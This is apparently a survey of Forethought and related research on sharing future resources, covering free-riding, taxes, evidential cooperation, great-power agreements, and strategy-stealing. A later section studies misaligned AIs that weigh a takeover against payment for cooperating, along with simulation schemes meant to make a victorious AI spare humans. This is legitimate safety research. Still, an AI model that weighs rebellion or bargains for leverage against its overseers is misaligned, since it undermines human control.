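Each person in the model would like everyone else to pay. If all the others contribute, someone who still spends $9,600 on private projects gets 260 + 495 = 755, compared with 505 for contributing. If no one else contributes, a person who does gets about 10, compared with 260 for spending the money privately. Private spending therefore gains a person 250 whatever the others do.

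Cullity defines the free-rider problem as a group's difficulty in producing a good efficiently when each member has an incentive not to contribute. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail if either drops out. Hume thought a thousand people could hardly agree to do the same, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

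A contract that took effect only if everyone signed could recreate the position of Hume's two neighbours, where neither has an incentive to free-ride. But then one irrational person, or one whose preferences the organisers had misjudged, could block the whole project. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign avoids that danger but brings back the incentive to free-ride.

Forethought modelled this kind of contract. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent, and the contract takes $1 from each signer if at least 900 sign. For simplicity, any money beyond the first $900 is wasted. If the contract succeeds, signers gain $9 − $1 = $8 and everyone else gains $9. A person's signature matters only if exactly 899 others sign, so people sign only if this is likely enough to outweigh the risk of paying $1 when the contract would have succeeded anyway. In the equilibrium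 where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

Contracts among larger groups need much larger gains to have a good chance of success. If 100 million people each value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, each signer would get $900 of benefit for $1, but the contract would have only a 0.001% chance of success. If they value it at a tenth of a cent, the benefit is $90,000 and the chance is 99%. In the model with 10 billion people, the shared good is worth at most twice what each person gives up. Each person would then sign with a probability of about 80%, so the chance that 90% sign would be practically zero.

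Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because agents are tempted to stay out of a contract that succeeds. Matching funds could attract more donations, but someone would have to provide them.

Economists have found similar problems with many other schemes. In an example from Saijo and Yamato's *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (2010), A has 3 units of wealth and B has 4. A's utility is what it keeps plus 2 ln g, and B's is what it keeps plus 3 ln g, where g is the total they spend on a public good. If both join an efficient scheme that charges each according to how much it values the good, A pays 2 and B pays 3. A's utility is then 4.2, but if A stays out, B still pays 3 and A gets 5.2. B likewise gets 5.8 by joining and 6.1 by staying out. Saijo and Yamato proved that, under mild conditions, every scheme has at least one case in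 which someone lacks a reason to join when all the others have joined. Forethought notes that the proof covers only certain single-round schemes, and that Forethought hasn't looked as hard for schemes with several rounds.

People can also hide how much they want a good. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied projects that need everyone's consent when each agent alone knows what the project is worth to it. They proved that as the number of agents grows, the chance that they approve a worthwhile project falls to zero. Even when agents know each other's valuations, Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found that very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome if agents first choose whether to take part in the bargaining.

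When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in experiments, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. Large groups can also succeed in theory. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group that succeeds if a certain fraction of its members take part. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls.

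The unanimous contract might work among perfectly rational agents that could read one another's preferences, since the organisers would know exactly who would sign. But Forethought points out that an agent expecting such an offer could alter itself to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then leave that agent out of the contract, and the others would provide the good it had originally wanted without its contribution. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign. The organisers could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but then agents would have a reason to alter themselves before the organisers did so.

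### Taxes and the people who don't want the good

A government can require everyone to pay. Christiano thinks this compulsion is essential to what the state achieves in feeding the hungry, and he rejects the common libertarian claim that donations could achieve the same. Forethought likewise considers government funding the best approach it knows of. Social norms also encourage people to contribute, but Forethought expects them to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, far smaller than the model's population of 10 billion. Cullity adds that penalties replace one free-rider problem with a milder one, because enforcement uses resources that would be saved if people contributed willingly.

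Taxes also fall on people who don't want what they pay for. If only 6 billion of the 10 billion people in Forethought's model value the shared good, the other 4 billion still pay for it.

| Who pays for the shared good | Utility of those who value it | Utility of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 260 | 260 |
| Only those who value it | 308 | 260 |
| Everyone | 505 | 10 |

If only those who value the shared good pay for it, they gain and nobody loses. But they gain much more by taxing everybody, and they have enough votes to do so. Christiano says he wouldn't mind much if the most selfish people lost out a little from redistribution, but in this model they keep only $100 of their $10,000. Forethought would prefer a system in which any group could fund what its members value without charging anyone else, but that would require solving the free-rider problem.

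### Other preferences

The result depends on the shape of people's utility functions. Forethought notes that people today who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely change how they divide their money between themselves and charity. If people always spend a tenth of their wealth on shared goods, neither coordination nor the number of owners changes the total spent on them.

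The next table compares several kinds of preference. In the second row, 100 people each have utility √x + 0.5√g, where x is what they spend on themselves and g is the total spent on the shared good. In the last row, a million people own two million galaxies. Each wants only one galaxy for private use and values a galaxy of the shared good less than a millionth as much as that one.

| Preferences | Share spent on the shared good by one ruler | By many owners without coordination | By many owners who coordinate |
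|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's main model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns to both kinds of spending | 20% | 0.25% | 96% |
| A fixed tenth for the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Private wants that one galaxy satisfies | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

With diminishing returns, dividing wealth among people who can't coordinate is worse for the shared good than leaving all the wealth with one ruler, because one person runs out of valuable private uses much sooner than a hundred people do. In the last row, the ruler keeps one galaxy and leaves the rest for the shared good, while a million owners keep a million galaxies for themselves. Among the preferences Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading wealth more widely sometimes did.

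People also need some goals in common, or they have nothing to fund together. If their values are identical, they don't need an agreement. If their values partly overlap, they may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. For example, someone who values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world gets ten times as much from an agreement among a billion compatriots as from a worldwide agreement among 10 billion people.

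Shared goals can also be bad. Forethought worries that people might join together to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to keep vast regions of space as uninhabited nature reserves, when it would have been better for them to spend the resources on themselves. It doesn't expect these harms to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Coordination could also make a group easier to extort, since one threat against something all its members care about affects everyone.

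### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Agents might fund some shared goods without contracts or taxes, even if they can never communicate. Oesterheld starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without talking to the others, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Taking the money leaves a player $5 richer than giving would, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if all give and only $5 if all take.

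A player who knows that the others think the same way can treat their own choice as evidence about what they will choose. If choosing to give makes it at least 14 percentage points more likely that each of the others gives, the player should expect at least 0.14 × $38, or $5.32, more from them, which is more than the $5. Oesterheld applies this reasoning to civilisations that can never affect one another, whether in separate parts of a vast universe or in different universes. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

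In Forethought's model, a ruler who owned all $100 trillion would spend nothing on the shared good. Suppose instead that 10 billion such rulers live in places that will never have contact. They think alike and value the same shared good, but have different private projects. If one ruler's decision to fund the shared good is evidence that all the others will do the same, each dollar spent on it is worth 0.05 to that ruler instead of 5 × 10^-12, so the ruler funds it. Nobody can free-ride, because keeping the money is evidence that the other rulers will keep theirs. This argument doesn't require power on Earth to be widely distributed. Forethought thinks each dollar could in effect be multiplied by more than 10^30, although its authors disagree about the multiplier's size.

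This kind of cooperation still only works if both sides can gain from it. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each ruling a separate universe with 100 tons of steel. Although they know that they make decisions in the same way, each ton of steel that one uses for the other's item is a ton less for their own, so the game is zero-sum and neither gains by cooperating. If each also becomes more efficient at making an item as output grows, splitting the steel between paperclips and staples is worse than specialising.

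Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. A shared interest would also change this case. Suppose the queen and king each value a ton of steel at 1 as their favourite stationery and at 0.6 as a beautiful sculpture in either universe. If both make only sculptures, each gets 0.6 × 200 = 120 instead of 100. With a thousand such monarchs, all would gain by making only sculptures if they valued each ton of sculpture above 0.001.

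All this requires an agent to judge an action partly by what it indicates about choices the action can't influence. Under causal decision theory, an agent should instead judge an action only by what it can bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers two isolated players who think alike. Both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did, but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The entry calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious" because one player's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate but doesn't cause the other to.

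The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the million is already either there or not. Their opponents reply that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational choices, and some add that it can be rational to train oneself beforehand to take only one box.

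Other critics accept evidential reasoning but doubt that it would change what anyone does. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks an agent's decisions may correlate much more strongly with those of agents that share its values than with those of agents that don't. Jim Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that the correlation is fragile because a person's decision might depend on their mood or on who explained the problem to them. He thinks someone's choice after lunch is far more likely to match their own choice before lunch than to match the choice of a random alien who accepts the same decision theory.

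If almost all the agents whose choices match the ruler's also want the ruler's private project built, spending on that project gets nearly the same multiplier as spending on the shared good. In Forethought's model, the shared good comes out ahead only if at most one in 5 billion of those agents wants the same private project. The objection is weaker if the ruler's private wants are strictly selfish. A ruler who wants to live in luxury gains nothing when an exact copy elsewhere lives in luxury, so the ruler could gain by cooperating even if all the matching agents were copies.

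### Many small owners

The people in Forethought's model gain more from an agreement when the same wealth is divided among more of them. With an agreement, each person's utility stays near 500 for any population above 5 billion, because total spending on the shared good hardly changes. Without one, each person's utility falls as their holding shrinks. But having more people also makes it harder to get everyone to contribute.

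Borders between governments can eliminate the gain. Suppose the 10 billion people live in three equal states, each of which can tax only its own citizens. A dollar from every citizen of one state, spent on the shared good, is worth about 0.017 to each of them, less than the 0.025 they would get from private projects. All three states therefore spend nothing on the shared good, although a single tax across all three would raise $99 trillion for it. For this reason, Forethought favours spreading power widely among people while keeping the number of governments small.

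Distance makes rules hard to enforce in space, so a government could build the tax into the probes before launch. Each colony would then devote a fixed share of its matter to the shared good. That would lock in the founders' idea of what was worth funding.

The people who own the most have the least reason to agree to a scheme. In the model, a scheme that leaves everyone with $100 gives each person a utility of 505, however much they paid in. Anyone who starts with more than $19,800, about twice the average, would be better off without the scheme. They would have had less reason to object before they knew they would be rich.

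## Agreements made before anyone knows what they will hold

In the first section, an agent with square-root utility that already held 90% of the stock had no reason to accept half of it. But if two agents with this utility don't yet know which of them will hold 90% and which 10%, both would rather agree on an equal split. If they wait to find out, each has an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.32)/2, or about 0.63, while a guaranteed half gives each 0.71.

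In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing how to organise society from behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew what position they would occupy in it. If they maximise expected utility, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this with agreements people could make before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. The comparison is imperfect because the parties would already know something about their prospects, and a party that expected to do well would demand better terms.

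### Settling before the coin lands

The agents don't need to have the same attitude to risk. In the first section, a linear agent A and a square-root agent B both preferred a certain 60:40 split to a coin flip for the whole stock. A needs 50% of the stock to give up the flip and B needs only 25%, which leaves 25% to divide between them. A 70:30 split, for example, raises A's utility from 0.5 to 0.7 and B's from 0.5 to about 0.55.

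After the coin lands, they can't make this deal. If A has won, handing over 30% of the stock would only make A worse off, and B has nothing to offer in return.

If two agents value resources linearly and agree about their odds of getting them, they gain nothing by agreeing on a split early, unless the alternative is a war or a race that would use up some of the resources.

Forethought's main example replaces A and B with the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and both sides have logarithmic utility. Using base-10 logarithms, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the race has an expected utility of 2 for each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore prefer any agreement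 that gave each more than 100 units.

A side with probability p of winning needs 10^(4p) units to give up the race, and the other side needs 10^(4(1 − p)). The table shows how much is left to bargain over.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Units it needs | Units the weaker side needs | Share of the total left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
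| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Some agreement is possible until one side is almost certain to win. Both sides would accept an equal split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

Waiting for more information tends to reduce what the governments can gain from an agreement. A rational government can't expect its own odds to improve, because if it did, it would already have raised its estimate. But the odds will move one way or the other. If they are even today and one side has a 90% chance a year from now, the amount left over will fall from 98% of the total to 60%.

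The stronger side may still want to wait. Say its chance of winning is 80% now and will be either 70% or 90% next year, with equal probability. Whenever the two sides sign, each gets what it needs plus half of what is left over. If they sign today, the stronger side gets 5,789 units and the weaker side 4,211. The stronger side values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units, and the weaker side values it as much as a guaranteed 3,759. These amounts add up to about 9,850, so both sides would do better than by waiting if they divided the full 10,000 today, with 6,150 for the stronger side and 3,850 for the weaker. Forethought argues that the weaker side can always give up enough of its share to make the stronger side prefer signing early.

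Such an agreement would require the eventual winner to give up thousands of units that it could keep by cheating. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to ignore retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that each side could still hurt the other. Each power could also install AI systems that would damage its own side if it cheated, or the two could jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI. A short-term agreement would be easier to sign, but if one side was stronger when it expired, the new terms would favour that side. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

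### Insurance between possible futures

People may also be unsure how much there will be to divide. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. There is a 50% chance that they will own 100 units each, perhaps because governments auction off the stars, and a 50% chance that they will own only 10 each. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they own 100 each, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if they own 10 each.

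| | Annie's units | Bob's units |
|---|---|---|
| Large total, no contract | 100 | 100 |
| Small total, no contract | 10 | 10 |
| Large total, with contract | 130 | 70 |
| Small total, with contract | 2 | 18 |

The contract raises Annie's average holding from 55 units to 66. It lowers Bob's average from 55 to 44, but raises the guaranteed amount he would consider as good as his uncertain prospects from 31.6 units to 35.5. In general, the agent that minds risk less insures the one that minds it more, and receives resources in return in the futures that have the most. If many people made such contracts, those who value each additional galaxy as much as the last would own a larger share if resources turned out to be plentiful, and everyone else would be better protected if resources turned out to be scarce.

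Two linear agents can make a similar deal if they care about different possible futures, just as they can swap near and distant galaxies if they care about different locations. Forethought imagines that Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that total utilitarianism is roughly correct, in which case she would value each unit of resources 100 times as much. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will own 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if the theory turns out to be correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected utility rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4.

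Ava can at most roughly double her expected utility by trading with one partner as rich as she is. In a large market, she could sell everything she would own in the 90% case and buy about nine times as much in the 10% case, which would multiply her expected utility by about 9. Even if she valued resources a trillion times as much in the unlikely case, her expected utility could grow at most tenfold.

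Ava and Ben also need a way to settle their bet. Forethought suggests they choose an AI model, a question and a date in advance, and cancel the deal if the model can't reach a conclusion. They might disagree about which model to trust, since the choice could decide the answer.

A more ordinary difficulty with contracts over stars is that the parties don't own any stars yet. If governments auction the stars, people can put today's money into escrow and let the contract's winner spend it at the auction. If every citizen instead receives an equal claim to the stars, today's money may become a tiny part of all wealth, and people would have to promise income they might never receive. Forethought thinks common-law courts would probably not enforce such promises.

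### Whether people should reflect first

Bob's contract with Annie is good for him only while he has logarithmic utility. If he later decides that distant galaxies matter as much as near ones, he will regret the contract even before he learns the outcome, because it cut his average holding from 55 units to 44. As an earlier section described, reflection might well change people's views in this direction. So the people most willing to trade away their share of a large future may be those who haven't yet thought about what they could do with it.

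Forethought considers this the main argument for waiting. Societies don't let children sign long employment contracts or take on debt, because children may not understand what they are giving up, and adults may understand just as little about what they would give up by trading away galaxies. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake after an intelligence explosion could be permanent, because people might no longer be able to work to earn back what they had lost.

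But waiting until everyone has reflected would rule out the deals that depend on nobody knowing the outcome. Forethought would allow some of them with safeguards. The simplest is a cap, such as a rule that nobody can stake more than 10% of their eventual claim. Governments could also require people to show that they understand a contract, or let a court later cancel deals that were unwise from the start. The court would have to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, since buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house never burns down.

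Forethought is most enthusiastic about agreements between great powers, though it thinks they are the hardest to achieve. It expects a future with two or more independent powers to allow more trade between people with different values than one with a single ruler. A great-power agreement also depends less on what people will want after reflection, provided they remain somewhat averse to the risk of losing everything.

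### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI might be one of the parties to an early agreement. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If the AI expects people to modify it or shut it down as soon as they notice the misalignment, it has little to lose by rebelling. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib makes the general point that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. People could therefore offer to pay the AI for cooperating and let it spend the money on its own goals.

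How much they must offer depends on the AI's utility function. Let p be the probability that a takeover would succeed and q the probability that people would really pay, both in the AI's estimation. If its utility is linear and the whole universe is worth 1, a takeover is worth p and an offer of a share x is worth qx. The AI cooperates if

x > p/q.

An agent with a 50% chance of success wants more than half the universe if it is certain the agreement will be kept. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance of that, it wants more than 98%.

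Forethought proposes training AIs to have a utility function like 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function has a ceiling of 1, and an AI with $394 is already 98% of the way there. A successful takeover would bring so much wealth that its utility would be practically 1, so attempting one is worth p. The AI prefers an offer of x dollars if

q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p,

which means

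x > 100 ln[q/(q − p)].

When p is 50% and q is 51%, this is 100 ln 51, or about $393.20, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Money the AI already has makes no difference, because it multiplies every e^(−0.01w) in the comparison by the same factor.

The next table compares these two AIs with one whose utility is logarithmic in stars. The logarithmic AI has one star if its takeover fails or people don't pay, and 10^22 stars if its takeover succeeds.

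| Chance of successful takeover | Chance of payment | Linear AI needs | Logarithmic AI needs | AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% of the universe | 25,000 stars | $22 |
| 50% | 99% | 51% | 130 billion stars | $70 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 37% of the universe | $393 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 7% of the universe | $294 |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

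Diminishing returns alone don't ensure that a distrustful AI will settle for little. The logarithmic AI would accept about a galaxy's worth of stars if it were nearly sure of getting them, but if it thinks people are only slightly more likely to keep their promise than it is to win, it wants more than a third of the universe. The third AI is cheap to satisfy because the value it gets from resources has a ceiling, and a few hundred dollars brings it almost to that ceiling.

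Developers wouldn't need to hit 0.01 precisely. At 0.000001, the AI would need about $3.9 million, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a superintelligence's work would easily cover. But too much risk aversion can lead the AI to steal. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at 0.01 but steals above about 0.07.

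Forethought recommends paying AIs much more than the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge an AI's preferences and partly because AIs may deserve fair treatment. If copies of the same AI don't care about one another's income, people would have to pay each copy separately. In return, people could ask AIs to reveal that they are misaligned, or to help with research on aligning more powerful ones.

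### Where such offers fail

The last row of the table shows the most important limit. No matter how risk-averse an AI is, it won't cooperate if it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be nearly certain of winning. It hopes to make deals with weaker AIs first, or with the same AIs earlier in training, when they might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test.

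The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers control most of what it sees and could fake the evidence that they intend to pay. Small promises are much easier to believe than promises of galaxies, since keeping them may be less trouble than faking the evidence, and developers can build up a record of paying small sums. Suppose people offer a linear AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they would keep their word, but the AI puts it at 25% because it can't check, the offer is worth only 12.5% of the universe to the AI. That offer would deter a takeover with a 10% chance of success but not one with a 20% chance, and people would be giving up half the future for that protection.

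People may be able to offer less of the universe when they are dealing with several AIs that have different goals. If ten linear AIs planned a takeover with a 50% chance of success and expected to share the universe equally, each one's expected share would be 5%. People could then offer slightly more than 5% to the first AI that exposed the plot, assuming it trusted them completely. The AIs would struggle to prevent this because they would also have trouble making binding promises to one another.

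A formal promise may add little for an AI that is easy to satisfy. If one person in a thousand later felt grateful enough to give it a thousandth of their resources, it would receive about a millionth of the universe, or 10^16 stars. An AI that wanted no more than that would have a good reason to help even without a promise.

Training may also be unable to produce the right preferences. Forethought is cautiously optimistic, mainly because risk aversion is a broad target and developers can easily reward it accurately, for example by rewarding an AI for choosing a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. But an AI can be cautious with small sums and still value galaxies in proportion to their number. Adding w/10^12 to the utility function above would hardly affect any choice about a few hundred dollars. If the universe were worth 10^30 dollars, though, the added term would dominate, and an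 AI with a 50% chance of taking over would again want about half of everything. Forethought expects even loose approximations to its formula to make deals possible. That seems right if the errors are in the AI's attitude to ordinary sums, but a very small error in how it values enormous sums could make the scheme fail.

### Buying concessions from AIs that won elsewhere

If an AI takes over, people in that future will have nothing to offer it. But people in other possible futures might, if AI development goes well there. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that they bargain for the survival of people in futures where an AI takes over. They would use a small part of their resources to simulate worlds in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. They would give ten real planets to an AI that left the simulated humans free and safe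 on Earth. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare the real humans.

An AI with linear utility loses one planet by sparing humanity if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. It should therefore spare humanity if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi considers the plan equivalent to acausal trade, in which parties that can never affect each other act on predictions of what the other will do. The simulations might also persuade an AI that cares only about the effects of its actions, because sparing the humans inside a simulation causes the AI to receive the ten planets.

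In effect, people would be buying insurance from the AI. They would give up planets in futures where they have plenty, so that they could keep one in futures where they would otherwise lose everything. Both sides can gain because many people care far more about the survival of everyone they know than about ten extra planets. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for total utilitarians, since two parties with linear utility can't gain by insuring each other.

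Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the survivors could afford it. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible result of a random quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and more likely results have more weight. If humanity's survival required 75 fair quantum coin flips to go the right way, the surviving branches would have a combined weight of 1/2^75, or about 2.6 × 10^-23. Even if survivors in those branches gave an AI all their 10^22 stars, a linear AI in the other branches would value the payment at

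10^22 × 2.6 × 10^-23 = 0.26 stars.

They couldn't buy even the Sun. The limit is about 73 coin flips, because 2^73 is close to 10^22.

More generally, let S be the weight of the surviving branches. If sparing humanity makes an AI lose a fraction c of its universe, the survivors must give up at least a fraction c(1 − S)/S of theirs. The Sun is about 10^-22 of the reachable stars, but leaving Earth habitable might also delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a one-year delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources, even if it were racing alien civilisations.

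| Weight of surviving branches | Survivors' payment for one star | Survivors' payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 10^21 | 1 part in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 10^19 | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 part in 10^12 | 100 times what they own |
| 1 in 2^75 | 4 times what they own | Far more than they own |

In reply to an objection to the plan, Greenblatt, who argued with Dai about waste in space races, said that about a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep humans alive. He guesses that beings who evolved naturally, including aliens, control about half of all resources, and that many would give some up to save others like themselves. He thinks they would have enough to do this even if their share were only a thousandth. He agrees that a survival rate of 1 in 10 billion would make trade difficult. Redwood Research's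 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the likely delay at less than a month and the loss at probably well under a billionth. That would make every figure in the table's last column at least ten times smaller, though survivors with a weight of 1 in 10 billion might still be unable to provide the resources needed.

The dispute is mostly about how much weight the surviving branches have. Soares points out that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival needn't think that it survives in 20% of branches, because they may not know whether the outcome is already settled. In comments on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt answers that quantum randomness a few decades ago affected who was born. If one researcher's existence reduces the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, a single random event has already changed the odds by far more than 1 in 2^75. Soares agrees that 75 coin flips could change a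 great deal over 50 years, but guesses that they would no longer be enough to save a world that is doomed today.

Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have less connection to us and many more doomed worlds to rescue. Soares also argued that survivors wouldn't know which doomed worlds really existed, so they would spread their payments over countless imaginary ones. After discussing a bet with Matolcsi, he conceded that this uncertainty needn't be so large and that AIs should accept the trade if the simulations are convincing. He still expects other bidders to compete for whatever the AI could give up, and thinks aliens may be more likely buyers than surviving humans.

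Even a willing AI might kill many people while taking over. Matolcsi would give the AI less for each person it killed, but a few planets matter very little to an AI compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

The survivors would also have to keep a promise after they had stopped needing the insurance. Matolcsi wants people to commit now, because he expects to care less about the deal once he and his friends are safe. Dai doubts that anything people do today could bind their future selves, and compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi thinks an adult would usually keep the promise if it required only a hundred-millionth of their money. Dai replies that utilitarians in the far future would miss that fraction more than we would, since they would have an equally good use for every unit of their resources.

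## Whether shares last: strategy-stealing and selection for expansion

A promise to share the universe has value only if the people who made it still own part of the universe when it comes due. In most of the examples so far, agents either held fixed shares or fought over them once. A share can also shrink gradually, because rivals are better at gathering resources or because competition favors agents that only want more resources. If dividing the future is constant-sum, a large group has some protection against rivals who are better at gathering resources.

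### What a constant-sum game guarantees

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor proved how much of a stock a large group can secure when everyone has the same options. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of the stock. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. They depend on the players' actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that players who swap actions also swap shares.

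Suppose that 99 of 100 players form a group and the last player is their rival. If each member uses the rival's strategy, making its own coin flips if the strategy involves any, then all 100 players have the same expected share of the stock, 1%, because the game is symmetric. The group can therefore expect 99%. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the group doesn't need to understand the world better than its rival does. Copying may not be the group's best plan, but the best plan must give it an expected share of at least 99%.

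If the rival is a team, the group divides into teams of the same size, and each team copies the rival's strategy. In general, a group with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the stock. Because the guarantee changes in steps, a group with 60% of the players is guaranteed an expected share of only half.

A game shows that the missing 10% can be a real loss. Five agents each own a fifth of the stock and pick red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour lose their holdings to those who pick the other. Two agents team up and pick one colour each. If the other three split two against one, each team ends up with half the stock. If all three pick the same colour, the pair gets everything. The three therefore own 60% of the stock but can end up with at most 50%. The rounding hardly matters when the rival is small, because a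 group with 98.5% of the players can still be sure of 98.48%.

Minorities have no such protection, even in a symmetric, constant-sum game. In one of Taylor's examples, players pick a number, and those who pick the most popular number divide the stock. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers, and 51 of 100 players secretly agree on one chosen at random. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the majority can expect to get more than 99.9% of the stock, leaving almost nothing for the minority.

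The guarantee also concerns average shares. A lottery that gave each of 100 players a 1% chance of owning the universe would satisfy it. Agents with linear utility wouldn't mind, but agents with diminishing marginal utility would much prefer to keep 1% each.

To copy a rival, the group must know what the rival is doing. A small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, although the copying plan doesn't require the large group to keep secrets among all its members. Taylor also points out that which actions are good depends on where an agent is. "Settle the nearest star" means something different to agents in different places, so a copier has to work out the rule behind a rival's action, and Taylor doesn't know how to do that in general.

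### From players to resources

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies Taylor's argument to a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI does, they should expect to control 99% of the future.

The argument needs what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people must have a similar strategy that would gain them as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people can copy a rival's plan for acquiring galaxies, but not a plan that only produces paperclips.

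Copying a strategy seems easiest when the plan is to gather resources. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that doesn't and put the returns into a different bank account. Some strategies work only for majorities. If a group succeeds by cooperating with everyone who shares its values, a group with more common values can copy it, but one with rarer values can't.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might not be able to make AI pursue their goals. If every very intelligent AI wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips too. Other ways involve human weakness. People need to stay alive and want to keep talking to one another, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them with a plague or manipulate them into changing their minds. People can also fail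 to pass on their values. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make later generations share them.

Spending habits also affect shares. If the AI starts with 1% of resources and devotes all of them to the long-run future, while people devote a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9% of spending on the future and might end up with about that share of it. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority could partly reverse, for instance by taxing savers.

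Agents with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to combine forces. Two AIs can agree on a weighted mixture of their aims, while people who don't yet know what they want have to set up a way to govern what they jointly acquire. Christiano suggests they could divide the proceeds or hold a lottery that gives one of them control.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. He adds that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm, so it doesn't have to outdo the minority by copying it. In the comments, Dai objects that people may be unable to understand a sophisticated strategy, let alone copy it. An AI that defers to their judgement would then inherit their mistakes, and rivals could exploit those mistakes.

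### When the more tolerant player surrenders

Even players with identical options and perfect understanding can do unequally well if the game isn't constant-sum. In a short game Dai devised to show this, at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own win at 3, B's win at 2 and a loss for both at 0. B values its own win at 3 and anything else at 0.

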